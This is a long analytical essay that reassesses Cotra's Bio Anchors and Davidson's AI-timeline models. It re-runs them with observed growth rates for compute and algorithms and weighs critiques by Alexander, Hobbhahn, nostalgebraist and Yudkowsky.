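Alexander next claims that the choice of anchors hardly matters because the high and low ones cancel out. He writes that the model's estimates barely change if you keep only the medium-horizon anchor (hours to days). This is right for the median, since that anchor's 3e34 FLOP is only about a factor of three below the overall median of 1e35. But this holds only if the high anchors are removed along with the low ones. Removing just the short-horizon anchor, which he says is ruled out, raises the overall median more than tenfold.

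He also understates the differences between horizons, which he calls small compared with the twelve orders of magnitude the model has to cross. The short-horizon and long-horizon medians are seven orders of magnitude apart, which is about six years of growth at the observed rates, or more than 17 at the rates Cotra assumed after 2025. The median dates agree because she put similar weight on either side of the middle. Someone confident in one of the outer anchors would get a very different date.

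A better reason to doubt the horizon figures is that nobody knows how to measure them. Cotra said that horizon length was her biggest source of uncertainty, and Karnofsky reports that technical reviewers found this part of the analysis the most contentious. Cotra tried a simple model in which a fraction q of the training data goes to skills with the shortest horizon, the same fraction of what remains goes to skills with a horizon ten times longer, and so on up to 32 years. The effective horizon is 4.4 years if q is 0.2 and 15 minutes if q is 0.8.

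Epoch's *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* tentatively concludes that horizon length can't in practice predict how much compute a task needs. Running a company has feedback loops of months or years, but a developer can do most of the training on quick tasks and add a small amount on slow ones. Multiplying all the training by the length of the slowest feedback loop therefore greatly overestimates the compute needed. How training data grows with model size is also uncertain. The most careful experiments on language, known as Chinchilla, found that data should grow in proportion to the number of parameters, faster than the power of 0.8 that Cotra used, which raises the compute requirement for a brain-sized model.

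### Cotra's own revision

Cotra moved towards shorter horizons in 2022. She had favoured long horizons mainly because she thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills as efficiently as a person, an ability evolution selected for in animals over generations lasting months or years. She later came to think that automating most of AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems could then develop the remaining capabilities. A model might be able to automate that research without learning as efficiently as a person, since there is a huge amount of code to train on and programming gives quick feedback.

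She also added an anchor for simply scaling up language models to roughly the size of a brain. Training could still include reinforcement learning, as long as that needed far less data than predicting text. Her short-horizon anchor had assumed a typical horizon of 32 seconds, but a language model's is about one second. Hadshar reports that this and several other changes moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040.

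The record comes closest to testing this language-model anchor. Dividing the short-horizon median by 32 gives a requirement of about 3e29 FLOP. Assuming algorithmic progress of 3x a year since 2020, the largest run of 2025 fell short by a factor of about 2.5, but GPT-6 Astra passed the requirement in 2026, when its nearly 1e27 FLOP was equivalent to about 7e29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms.

Whether GPT-6 Astra is evidence against the anchor depends on the definition of transformative AI. Cotra's 2022 standard was AI that automates enough AI research to speed up progress manyfold. METR estimated a doubling in speed for Anthropic, which falls short of that standard but is too close to it to justify removing the anchor's lower half.

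## What do the models predict when the observed growth rates are put in?

With the observed growth rates, Cotra's model puts transformative AI at around 2030 instead of 2050, and Davidson's puts full automation in late 2034 instead of 2040. Davidson's model gives a date before 2030 only if the user also cuts its compute requirement by a factor of 5,000, which is a matter of judgement.

GPT-3's training compute was a little over 11 orders of magnitude below Cotra's median requirement of 1e35 FLOP. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6x a year, but it grew 10.7x. Growth of 3.6x a year adds 0.56 orders of magnitude annually, so closing a gap of 11 orders would take about 20 years. At 10.7x, which adds 1.03 orders a year, it would take about 11 years.

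By 2025, the faster growth had put effective compute about 230 times above the forecast. A forecaster who noticed this could correct the level, the growth rate or both:

| Correction made in 2025 | Orders of magnitude left | Yearly growth | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.2 | 3.6x | 2040 |
| Level only | 5.8 | 3.6x | 2035 |
| Growth rate only | 8.2 | 10.7x | 2033 |
| Both | 5.8 | 10.7x | 2031 |

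Correcting the level makes the predicted date about four years earlier, and correcting the rate makes it about seven years earlier. The rate matters even more for more distant targets, because correcting the level still moves the date by only four years.

### Crox's re-run of Davidson's model

In 2025 John Crox put Epoch's measurements into the playground version of Davidson's simulation, so the forecast he started from was 2040 rather than the 2043 median of the random runs. Epoch's figures at the time were 4x to 5x a year for growth in training compute and 3x a year for improvement in algorithms, or about 12x a year for effective compute.

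The simulation has no setting for "growth in effective compute", so Crox had to change the research and investment that produce it:

- **Training compute.** He raised the growth of the share of the world's AI chips that goes to the largest run. He left spending on chips alone, because he thought the AI boom had not yet increased chip production much.
- **Hardware.** He let labour and capital in hardware research grow from the start at the rates Davidson reserved for the years after wake-up.
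- **Algorithms.** He kept Davidson's 1.25 doublings of efficiency per doubling of research input and made the input grow 2.4x a year, since 2.4^1.25 is about 3.

Separately, he cut the requirement for full automation from 1e36 to 2e32 FLOP, measured with 2022 algorithms. The results were:

| Settings changed | Full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Growth rates only | late 2034 |
| Requirement only | 2032 |
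| Both | late 2028 |

Crox attributes about half of the change to the growth rates. That is true if the growth rates are updated first, which accounts for about five of the 11 years. They account for only about three if the requirement is lowered first. In either order, the lower requirement accounts for at least as much of the change as the growth rates do.

If training compute simply grew 12x a year from GPT-4's 2.1e25 FLOP in 2022, it would reach 1e36 FLOP in about 2032. The simulation probably takes longer to get there because it limits the largest run to 10% of the world's AI chips. Crox made the largest run's share of chips grow faster, so that share reaches the limit sooner.

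### Where the lower requirement comes from

Crox estimated that the best AI models of late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had an effective compute of about 1e27 FLOP. He could calculate the compute of Meta's Llama 3.1 from its published size and training data, but he had to guess the size of the other two from what the companies charged to use them. He judged that such models could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. Davidson's best guess was that going from 1% to 100% automation takes six orders of magnitude of effective compute. Starting from 2.5%, a little over five remain, so 100% automation would take 2e32 FLOP.

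The 2.5% is the weakest number in the calculation, and Crox says it is hard to support with data. He cites METR tests from 2024, in which AI matched researchers who had 30 minutes for some tasks and about four hours for others. But those tasks were self-contained, and the results don't show what share of a researcher's job AI could take over. He also checked the low end of his range against willingness to pay. If AI did 1% of the work of a researcher paid $500,000 a year, the researcher might pay roughly $500 a month for it, and Crox thought the true figure was probably higher.

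The percentages also measure different things. Davidson's gap is about cognitive tasks across the economy, while Crox's 2.5% is about AI research, which the model automates earlier. At wake-up, for example, AI can do 20% of AI research but only 6% of all tasks. At that ratio, 2.5% of AI research would be about 0.75% of the economy, and the requirement would be a little over 1e33.

Neither problem changes the date much. At 12x a year, a requirement five times higher adds about eight months. The width of the gap matters more, and Davidson thought the part from 20% to 100% alone could span one to eight orders of magnitude. If the full gap were eight orders instead of six, the requirement could be up to 100 times higher. That would add at most about two years at 12x a year, or five at the original rates.

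Lowering the requirement moves the date in Davidson's model by about a decade, even with the growth rates unchanged. Epoch AI also offers an "aggressive" version of the 10,000 random runs, which differs from the standard version only in having lower requirements. With a median requirement of about 1e31 FLOP, its median date for full automation is late 2033, compared with 2043 in the standard version.

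### How 2030 became the headline

Crox based his overall estimate of 2030 on three scenarios he worked out in a spreadsheet, not on a run of the simulation, because the playground doesn't allow fine adjustments. In two of the scenarios, he slowed growth over time. He left out AI's contribution to research until about a year before full automation.

| Scenario | AI research automated in 2024 | Gap from 1% to 100% | Yearly growth in training compute | Yearly algorithmic progress | Full automation |
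|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 10% | 4.5 orders of magnitude | no slowdown | no slowdown | 2026 |
| Central | 2.5% | 6 | 4x, falling to 2.5x | 3x, falling to 2.25x | 2027 to 2028 |
| Conservative | 1% | 8 | 4x, falling to 1.5x | 1.5x | 2035 |

He gives a mean of 2030, close to a simple average of the three dates. That average is later than the central scenario's date because the conservative date is much further from the central date than the aggressive date is.

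Alexander's summary leaves most of this out. He writes that Davidson's model gives 2030 when Crox recalculates it with Epoch's numbers. Epoch's numbers alone move the model's date from 2040 to late 2034, and the rest of the shift comes from the lower requirement. Alexander uses the result to show that the forecast failed because of a few measurable inputs, but correcting those inputs in Davidson's model accounts for only about half of the ten-year shift.

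Crox and Alexander also disagree about how fast the original models expected effective compute to grow. Crox says 2.5x a year and Alexander says 3.6x. Davidson's starting settings have spending on the largest training run growing 1.9x a year and algorithms improving 1.24x, for a combined 2.4x, or 2.8x with hardware gains. Cotra's rates after 2025 also come to about 2.5x. Alexander's figure doesn't match any period in either model, though it is close to the average of Cotra's rates from 2020 to 2030. He also gives 3.6x as the observed growth in physical compute, so he may have used that number here by mistake.

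If growth were constant, 11 orders of magnitude would take 28 years at 2.5x a year and 20 years at 3.6x. But in Davidson's simulation, 2.5x describes only the years before wake-up. Effective compute has to grow an average of 3.9x a year to get from GPT-4 in 2022 to 1e36 FLOP in 2040, with most of that growth coming late in the period. Alexander's 3.6x therefore describes the whole path reasonably well, though Crox's 2.5x better describes the years that can be checked.

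### Cotra's model with the observed rates

Cotra's model is simple enough to recalculate by hand. The next table shows when effective compute reaches her median requirement of 1e35 FLOP, assuming that growth in spending on a single run slows to 3% a year once spending reaches $200 billion. Her own inputs give 2047, a few years before her published median, because the calculation ignores her caps on algorithmic progress and the differences between anchors.

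The projection using observed rates starts from Grok 4, which took 5e26 FLOP and $490 million to train. From there, training compute grows 5x a year and its cost grows 3.5x, following Epoch AI's trends. Algorithmic progress is 3x a year from 2020, the usual estimate for language models.

| Inputs | Date reached |
|---|---|
| Cotra's own | 2047 |
| Observed training compute, Cotra's algorithmic progress | 2043 |
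| Cotra's training compute, observed algorithmic progress | 2033 |
| Both observed | 2030 |
| Both, with the long-horizon anchor's requirement of 1e38 | 2035 |
| Both, with training compute growing 2.5x a year after 2025 | 2032 |
| Both, with training compute fixed at Grok 4's level | 2037 |
| Both, with algorithms improving 1.57x a year | 2038 |
| Both, with algorithms improving 6x a year | 2028 |

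Alexander claims that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close to current expectations. He is right about Cotra's model, where that change moves the date by 14 years. Correcting training compute alone moves it by only four years, because spending in that case reaches $200 billion around 2030 and almost stops growing.

Cotra's model gets to 2030 without a lower compute requirement, while Davidson's doesn't. This is partly because Davidson set a higher requirement, 1e36 FLOP instead of 1e35, and counted algorithmic gains only from 2022, so the gains from 2020 to 2022 don't help to meet it. His limit on the largest run's share of chips also takes effect earlier than Cotra's limit on spending.

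The last two rows use algorithmic progress rates of 1.57x and 6x a year, both within the range of published estimates, and their dates are ten years apart. Raising the requirement a thousandfold, to the long-horizon anchor's median, adds only five years. At Cotra's original rates, it would have added about 12.

All the rows with faster algorithms ignore Cotra's caps on algorithmic progress. The lowest cap would already have stopped that progress by 2025, so changing only the halving times in her spreadsheet would give a much later date.

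### The superforecasters' inputs

In 2023 Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute instead put the superforecasters' answers from the 2022 tournament into Cotra's model, keeping her distribution for the compute requirement. The median date moved from 2050 to about 2090.

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 | about $400 million in 2024 |
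| Doubling time of that cost | 2 to 2.5 years | 8.4 years | about 7 months |
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8e18 in 2025 (her 2022 revision) | 7e17 in 2024 | about 1e18 in 2025 |
| Halving time of compute prices | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | 1.7 years since 2023 |
| Halving time from algorithmic progress | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years | about 8 months |

Spending caused most of the delay, followed by the slower fall in prices. According to Hadshar, the superforecasters' inputs gave a 20% chance that transformative AI would be affordable by 2050 and 60% by 2100, while Cotra's gave 46% and 78%. Using the aggressive end of each of the superforecasters' ranges brought the median only to about 2065, and using the conservative end put it after 2100.

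The spending forecast was too low almost immediately. The superforecasters' range for 2024 was $10 million to $70 million, and GPT-4.5 cost several times the upper end. The doubling time comes from their answers for 2024 and 2050. Together with the $35 million, it implies that the largest run of 2050 would cost about $300 million. GPT-4.5 cost more than that in 2024, according to Epoch AI's central figures, so developers passed the 2050 forecast 26 years early.

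Multiplying the superforecasters' forecasts of spending and FLOP per dollar implies that the largest training run in 2024 would use about 2.5e25 FLOP. OpenAI used 2.1e25 FLOP to train GPT-4 in 2022, the year of the tournament. Many participants had estimated current costs and applied a modest multiplier. One of their written arguments was that training costs had been stable at around $10 million for several years.

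Grok 4's developer got about 1e18 FLOP per dollar in 2025, which is much closer to their figure of 7e17 than to Cotra's revised figure of 3.8e18. Hadshar had written in 2023 that their figure was already too low and that Cotra's would necessarily prove more accurate. The comparison isn't exact, because the tournament asked about the retail price of chips and Cotra's model uses the cost of renting them.

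The superforecasters expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did. Hadshar tried lengthening their halving time from 1.6 to 2.7 years, to match Cotra's allowance for harder tasks, and the results barely changed. Cotra's caps probably explain some of this, because they limit the long-run contribution of faster progress.

When asked directly, the superforecasters gave transformative AI a 3.75% chance by 2070, while Cotra's model with their inputs gives about 35%. So they would not have endorsed 2090 either. Evidently they also doubted the model's other assumptions, or they had a different event in mind, since the survey defined transformative AI as a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%.

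### Can the growth continue?

Cotra's requirement distribution gives median dates from 2030 to 2090, depending on the growth rates used. The 2030 date requires the growth of 2020 to 2025 to continue for another five years, which would be very difficult for training compute. If training compute grows 5x a year from Grok 4, the largest run of 2030 would use about 1.6e30 FLOP and cost more than $200 billion in chip rental. Running for nine months at one-third utilisation, it would need the equivalent of about 200 million H100s. Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million by the end of 2025.

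Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* nonetheless treats something on this scale as possible. It projects that on current trends the largest models of 2030 will require hundreds of billions of dollars, gigawatts of power and 1,000 times the compute of the largest models at the time of writing. AI developers' revenue could cover the cost, since it will reach hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030 if it keeps tripling each year.

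A later article, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), gives more reason for doubt. It estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute had been growing about 4x a year while the world's grew 3x. At those rates, the two companies' share would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% within five. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the world's total. Investment in AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and keeping up 4x growth would mean more than doubling that investment every year. Epoch thinks that is feasible only if AI makes the whole economy grow much faster.

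Construction also limits growth, because larger data centres take longer to build. *Slowdown After 2028* extrapolates from the computing power of the leading training systems, which rose about 160-fold in four years, or 3.55x a year. It projects slower growth after 2028. The 3.55x rate is below Epoch's 5x partly because it doesn't count longer training runs.

Crox expected energy shortages to stop further growth at around 1e29 FLOP of physical compute, and shortages of chips and training data to stop it at around 1e30. A run of 1.6e30 FLOP exceeds all of these limits. His own result of late 2034, from growth rates alone, has a similar problem. With 3x algorithmic progress until then, reaching 1e36 would still take a run of nearly 1e30 FLOP, or somewhat less if AI had sped up the research.

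A ceiling on training compute would delay Cotra's date less than one might expect. If no run ever exceeded 1e29 FLOP, better algorithms would have to supply the remaining factor of a million. Improving 3x a year from 2020, they would reach it in 2033. But algorithms are unlikely to keep improving at that pace once compute stops growing, because some improvements help only in larger runs. The mid-2030s is therefore a more defensible estimate if compute stalls.

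The slowdown may already have begun. GPT-6 Astra, the largest known run of 2026, used about twice Grok 4's compute. If algorithmic progress is 3x a year, that is equivalent to 8e28 FLOP with 2022 algorithms, and Crox's requirement is about 2,500 times larger. Effective compute would reach the requirement by late 2029 if training compute returned to growing 5x a year, and by mid-2030 if it grew 2.5x a year. His 2030 estimate is still consistent with these growth rates, but the simulation's late 2028 date now looks too early unless AI speeds up the research considerably.

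### Crox's predictions for 2025 and 2026

Crox also described what he expected to see along the way, mostly in his central scenario, and several of those statements can now be checked.

| Expectation | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2025's leading model uses about 10x GPT-4's compute | Grok 4 used about 24x, GPT-5 about 5x | about right |
| AI companies' revenue grows 3x to 10x in 2025 | 4.7x for the leading developers combined, about 10x for Anthropic | right |
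| AI can automate about 10% of AI research by the end of 2025 | nobody measured it | unknown |
| Investment surges in 2026 | about $1 trillion a year in chips and data centres | right |
| The largest training runs of 2027 use data centres costing about $10 billion | Anthropic agreed in 2026 to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent xAI's | too low |
| Aggressive scenario: AI can automate all tasks by the end of 2026 | no model met Epoch's standard for employees in November 2026 | wrong |

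Crox's central scenario puts Davidson's wake-up in 2026, and the investment surge doesn't show whether it has happened. Crox described wake-up as trillions of dollars of investment across the whole supply chain, and the total is still below that. Epoch AI also finds that the largest cloud companies' investment has been growing at a fairly steady 70% a year, with no sudden acceleration.

Crox conceded soon after publication that data centres would cost more than he had assumed. He had expected the final training run to use roughly half of a company's compute budget. When he learned that GPT-4.5 had used only about 5% of OpenAI's, he noted that this partly supported his cost figures for individual runs. But it also meant that the model could no longer be used to show that such runs were affordable, because a company would have to spend far more in total than the cost of the run.

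He also expected AI in 2026 to write strong first drafts of important work for people to refine. Epoch's test doesn't refute this, since a useful first draft can fall well short of what an employer would accept from staff. But the test is strong evidence against the aggressive scenario, which has less than a month left to come true.

Crox's least accurate prediction for 2026 may be about how much AI would speed up research. He expected that AI would be able to do about 30% of cognitive work that year, but that the overall pace of AI progress would barely increase until 2028. METR's central estimate for October 2026 was that capabilities at Anthropic were already advancing about twice as fast as before. If that is right, AI began to speed up research about two years earlier than in Crox's central scenario, even though the largest known training run was smaller than expected from the trend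 he used.

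## Did the numbers fail, or the method?

Correcting the rate of algorithmic progress alone moves the date in Cotra's model by 14 years, so most of her error was numerical. But we can't yet tell whether her method was right, because its central quantity, the compute requirement, is still untested.

Critics have offered five explanations of what went wrong. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that one input was wrong but the model's structure held up. It also quotes Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, who wrote in 2022 that the model was overconfident because it used fixed values for uncertain quantities. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued that the model looked complicated but depended on one or two inputs chosen with little research. Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) rejected the approach altogether. The fifth explanation is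 that Cotra's answer reflected what sounded reasonable to the people around her.

Each explanation implies something that the others don't:

| Explanation | What should be true if it is right |
|---|---|
| One input was wrong (Alexander) | Correcting that input is enough, and AI keeps improving in line with effective compute |
| Uncertain quantities had fixed values (Hobbhahn) | Replacing the values with ranges makes early dates much more likely |
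| The result hung on weakly researched inputs (nostalgebraist) | The least researched inputs have the largest errors |
| Brain-based estimates are irrelevant (Yudkowsky) | The advances come from methods outside the model |
| The answer came first | Judgement calls all lean one way, and dates follow opinion instead of measurements |

### One wrong input

Alexander defends the method by arguing that AI has improved in the way Cotra assumed. Developers built larger data centres, performance rose fairly predictably with compute, and researchers could still express the gains from better methods as a multiple of compute. He counts only two breaks in the trends. The first, which Cotra knew about, came around 2010, when training runs began growing faster. The second came in 2024, when models began to use much more compute while answering and time horizons started to grow faster. He thinks the second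 was too small to show up on a scale of orders of magnitude.

A critic replied in 2026 that the 2024 break was just the sort of change Yudkowsky had in mind. Each numbered GPT model up to GPT-4 had taken about 100 times the training compute of the one before, but GPT-5 took at most about ten times GPT-4's. Another commenter defended Cotra by arguing that the gain was a one-off, because letting a model compute for longer soon costs more than hiring a person. Epoch's figures support this defence, since a tenfold saving in pretraining equals about one year's growth in effective compute at the observed rates.

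How much the break mattered also depends on how algorithmic progress is measured. Measured by text prediction, algorithms had been improving by about 3x a year since well before 2020, so Cotra's rate of 1.3x was wrong from the start. On the benchmark scale built by Ho, Denain and colleagues, a crude calculation gives an improvement of only about 1.6x a year before April 2024, not far above Cotra's rate, and about 12x a year afterwards. Her error up to 2023 is also small by Gundlach and colleagues' accounting.

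If the benchmark figures are right, Cotra's number was nearly adequate until developers changed how they trained models. That is closer to Yudkowsky's explanation than to Alexander's, although the speed-up began several months before the first reasoning models came out.

Alexander's check on the corrected model is also weak. He counts the re-run date of 2030 as a success because it "matches the current vibes", but current opinion is also a forecast. The agreement is partly circular, because some of the people who hold that opinion learned to think about the question from Cotra's report. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, has called the report the best thing written on AI timelines.

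### Fixed values for uncertain quantities

Hobbhahn objected that the model treats the halving times for compute prices and for algorithmic progress as single numbers, when they are uncertain and can change over time. Alexander added that the resulting forecast gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median.

By a rough calculation, a forecaster in 2020 who used a range of rates for algorithmic progress, instead of a single rate, would have put the chance that transformative AI is affordable by 2030 at about 16% rather than 11%. Cotra's inputs imply about 9e27 FLOP of physical training compute in 2030. If better algorithms halve the compute required every two and a half years, the approximate distributions for her anchors give the 11% chance. (Her published figure is about 8%.) The chance rises to 17% with the 16-month halving time that Hernandez and Brown measured, and to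 29% with nine months. Giving these three halving times probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% produces the 16%.

Hobbhahn was right that the model was overconfident, but this explains only a small part of the error. Even if the fastest of the three rates were certain, the model would give less than a one in three chance by 2030, because Cotra had already spread the compute requirement over 22 orders of magnitude. Davidson's model is further evidence. His random runs used ranges and still gave a later median than the single run on his best guesses, so ranges help only if they extend far enough in the right direction.

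Ranges also show which inputs matter most. Alexander suggests that a formal sensitivity analysis would have identified algorithmic progress as crucial. Cotra did discuss which parameters were most important and let readers change them, but she spent the least time on algorithmic progress, which turned out to matter most.

### Thin research

Nostalgebraist's main objection concerned Moore's law, the long-running trend towards cheaper computing. If computing gets cheaper indefinitely, even an absurdly large training run eventually becomes affordable, and the anchors do little except determine when. Alexander replied that the model has many background assumptions, such as that no meteor hits the Earth, and is still useful because it calculates a date from them.

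Cotra's original forecast depended heavily on cheaper chips. With her inputs, spending on a single training run reaches its limit around 2040, and nearly all the growth after that has to come from hardware and algorithms. The re-run forecast depends much less on cheaper chips. Even if training compute never rose above Grok 4's level, algorithms improving 3x a year would be enough to meet the median requirement in 2037.

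Nostalgebraist's better objection, raised almost as an aside, was that Cotra had taken her rate of algorithmic progress from one paper on image classifiers. But a lack of research doesn't explain which of her inputs failed. She also spent relatively little time researching spending and chip prices, yet her forecast of training compute for 2025 was only 20% too low, partly because some errors cancelled.

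More time on algorithms might not have fixed the rate either, because she knew of only two papers that had tried to measure it systematically. But with more time, she might have decided not to adjust Hernandez and Brown's published halving time of 16 months. With that figure and her other inputs unchanged, the model reaches the median requirement in about 2040, which would have accounted for seven of the 14 years.

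### Can brains date AI?

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky argues that when AI arrives depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much computing power AI requires at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the first of these. The brain is a single data point about how much computing power evolution needed, and evolution's methods were very unlike an engineer's.

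His analogy is electrical power. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast that AI will arrive when a computer can draw 20 watts. People know enough about how brains and chips use energy to see at once why that comparison fails. He thinks comparing their computation looks better only because people know less about how each uses computation.

In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky wrote that he would take a forecast based on power consumption seriously if AI's performance improved systematically with the power it used, and if AI was just approaching the brain's power use as it began to succeed at tasks like vision. He thought computation met the equivalent conditions. Performance has kept rising with compute since then, which strengthens his first point. There has been less support for the idea that the brain's level of compute marks a threshold.

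Carl Shulman, who later influenced Cotra's 2022 revision, argued in the comments under Yudkowsky's essay that forecasters should give compute the most attention because, over the history of AI, computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of researchers by only a few. Vanessa Kosoy objected that a constant number of researchers still produces better algorithms every year. At the observed rates, compute and algorithms contribute similar amounts to progress. If training compute grows 5x a year and algorithms improve 3x, physical compute accounts for about 60% of the growth in effective compute. If algorithms improve 6x, it accounts for slightly less than half.

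Yudkowsky also tested Cotra's halving time against the past. He calculated that, if it were right, researchers using only pre-Transformer methods could have matched GPT-2 with about twice its compute. With the methods of 2006, they could have built a program that played professional-level Go using 8 to 16 times the compute of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. He found both implausible.

Later evidence supports him on GPT-2. The Transformer's estimated advantage over the older LSTM design was about 77-fold at 2017 levels of compute, two years before GPT-2. Even if that estimate is rough, twofold was far too low.

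The Go example shows a problem that a better estimate of the halving time wouldn't fix. Mark Xu suggested in the comments that each method has a range within which extra compute helps, beyond which the gains mostly stop. Kosoy then asked what it means to state the requirement for transformative AI in terms of 2020 algorithms. If extra compute stops improving those algorithms' results before they reach transformative AI, no realistic amount of compute would be enough.

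Paul Christiano's chess data suggest that a program with modern software could have won the 1995 computer chess championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's computing power. This means the computing power needed halved about every three and a half years over roughly 20 years, slower than even Cotra's main assumption. But the 1995 program can't be scaled up to play like a modern one, so the software gain is far larger when the goal is to match modern play. Conversions between old and new algorithms are therefore most reliable over short distances, and Cotra's median requirement was 11 orders of magnitude above the computing power used to train GPT-3.

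**New methods.** Yudkowsky expected that developers would reach advanced AI by a route Cotra hadn't imagined, at least if it took until 2040. He thought that a GPT-style model scaled up to the size of a brain would probably level off not far beyond GPT-3. Alexander answers that no new paradigm had appeared by 2026. Karnofsky had argued that a replacement for deep learning (training large neural networks) by 2040 was far from certain, because deep learning had led the field for nearly a decade.

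The record so far favours Karnofsky, but it is harder to interpret than either side suggests. Developers still train neural networks by adjusting their parameters step by step, but reinforcement learning supplied much of the progress of 2025. Whether that is a new method or an improvement to the old one depends partly on how one defines a method. Yudkowsky also argued that if developers had two routes to advanced AI, they would take the cheaper one. His prediction that estimates like Cotra's would be too late has held up better than his reason for it.

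### The same method in earlier years

Brain-based forecasts haven't all been too late. Yudkowsky says Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI for 2010, which was too early. Commenters disputed this reading. In his 1988 book, Moravec predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would have enough computing power for human-level AI before 2010, and a $1,000 computer would by 2030. Kokotajlo found that Moravec also expected in the book that machines would surpass people in every important way within 50 years. On that reading, the 1988 forecast may turn out better than Cotra's. Karnofsky considers even a prediction of 2010 to 2020 impressive for its time, because most people then ignored the possibility.

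Yudkowsky himself wrote in 1999, as a teenager, that 2020 was the most realistic date for a self-improving AI to surpass humanity. He mentions this in the essay but refuses to argue from his own mistake that nobody else can do better.

His larger historical argument uses Charles Platt's rule of thumb that forecasters always put human-level AI 30 years away. Cotra's 2020 report gave a median of 2050, which was 30 years away. Karnofsky replied that past forecasts don't follow the rule closely. A reader fitted a trend line to those forecasts and agreed that the line would put a forecast made in 2020 more than 30 years out. When the reader excluded forecasts of dates after 2100, the typical forecast was 25 years out. The data are too scattered to show much either way.

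A better way to tell Platt's rule from a sound method is to compare the dates predicted in different years. If the rule holds, the predicted date moves a year later every year, whereas a sound method gives roughly the same date whenever someone runs it. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, the character representing Open Philanthropy says that Cotra's report tries to show that its method would also have given a date of about 2050 in earlier years.

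A rough calculation supports this. Someone running the model in 2019 could have started from AlphaStar's 1e23 FLOP and $1 million, and used the growth of 11.5x a year that OpenAI had just reported, along with Cotra's other inputs. Spending would then reach her $200 billion limit in late 2024, when the largest run would use about 1e29 FLOP. After that, almost all further progress would come from cheaper chips and better algorithms, and the model would reach the median requirement in 2046, one year earlier than with her own inputs.

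This is evidence against Platt's rule, but not evidence that the date is accurate. The result is stable because of the spending limit and the slow rates that apply after it, and both runs share the same error about algorithms. Cotra's next forecast didn't follow the rule either, since her median went from 30 years away in 2020 to 18 years away in 2022.

A harder test would be to apply the method to abilities that AI already has, such as recognising objects or speech, and compare its estimates with the compute that training took. One critic expected the method to badly overestimate that compute.

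### A bound or a best guess?

Karnofsky agreed with much of the criticism of the report but still found it useful. He thought it very unlikely that anyone would build transformative AI by the brute-force training the report describes. He cared more that by 2060 companies could afford almost any training run one could imagine needing, and that researchers would have had 40 years to solve the other problems. He thought this limited how late transformative AI was likely to arrive.

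Cotra argues in her report that once developers can afford one route, they will take either that route or a cheaper one, so the date when the known route becomes affordable is a soft upper limit. This answers Yudkowsky's complaint that she ignored other methods. He replied that the date isn't a limit unless the known route works, and he thought it probably didn't.

Jennifer Lin made a similar point in a 2022 review, and it applies even to the evolution anchor. She argued that researchers can't simply repeat evolution's search because they don't know how to specify a set of algorithms that contains a general intelligence and can be searched efficiently.

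Reading the report as a bound also conflicts with Cotra's own recommendation to treat her result as a rough central estimate. She thought other considerations, such as the time needed to assemble training data, roughly offset the chance of a route that needs less compute. Karnofsky quotes this recommendation in his reply.

Karnofsky also gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance by 2036 and about a 50% chance by 2060, and he had little sympathy for anyone who put the chance by 2036 above 50%. With the observed growth rates, Cotra's own distribution gives more than 50% by 2036, except in the re-runs where training compute stays frozen or algorithms improve at the slowest estimated rate. His 50% upper limit for 2036 therefore depended on the mistaken inputs. His 10% lower limit still stands, though nothing that happened by 2025 could have refuted it.

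The evolution anchor has also attracted ridicule, because nematodes, a group of tiny worms, account for more than 90% of the computation in it. A critic argued in 2026 that if a method can produce such a number, its other numbers shouldn't be trusted either. He compared the report to an economist's growth forecast that includes a 10% chance of the Second Coming and a 10% chance of help from aliens. He likened Alexander's defence, that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, to a minister saying the same of those two scenarios. His criticism is a fair reason to doubt the spread of the anchors, but it doesn't explain the size of the error. Dropping the evolution anchor would cut the median requirement to about a fifth and bring the date forward by two or three years at Cotra's growth rates.

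### Did the answer come first?

Alexander wrote that misjudging one parameter can ruin a whole project. A commenter suggested instead that social pressure may have more or less settled the answer in advance. On this view, if Cotra had started with a better estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress, she would have adjusted something else until the date sounded reasonable again. The commenter meant ordinary motivated reasoning, not dishonesty.

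Alexander replied that she had little room to adjust, because only one usable study of algorithmic progress existed and her other inputs were more or less correct. He added that her forecast date would still have been too late if she had rounded the study's rate up instead of down.

Cotra's 2022 update is a good test, because it shows what she changed when she moved her median from 2050 to 2040. Her chance of transformative AI by 2036 rose from 15% to 35%, which by her own calculation meant she had found evidence three times as likely in a world where it arrives by then as in one where it doesn't. She listed her reasons roughly in order of importance:

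- **A lower bar.** Automating most AI research would be enough. If such systems sped up the field tenfold, ten years of remaining work on a system that automates science would take one.
- **Shorter training horizons.** This followed largely from the lower bar, because a model seemed able to learn AI research from quick feedback.
- **Feedback from investment.** Useful products would attract more money for research on chips and software, and early systems would do some of that research themselves.

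Smaller reasons included the continued success of deep learning, surprisingly good benchmark results and a correction to her estimate of the price of compute, which turned out to make her forecast worse. She did not list a faster measured rate of algorithmic progress. A reader asked whether she still assumed that efficiency doubled every two and a half years, since newer data suggested a doubling time of about one year.

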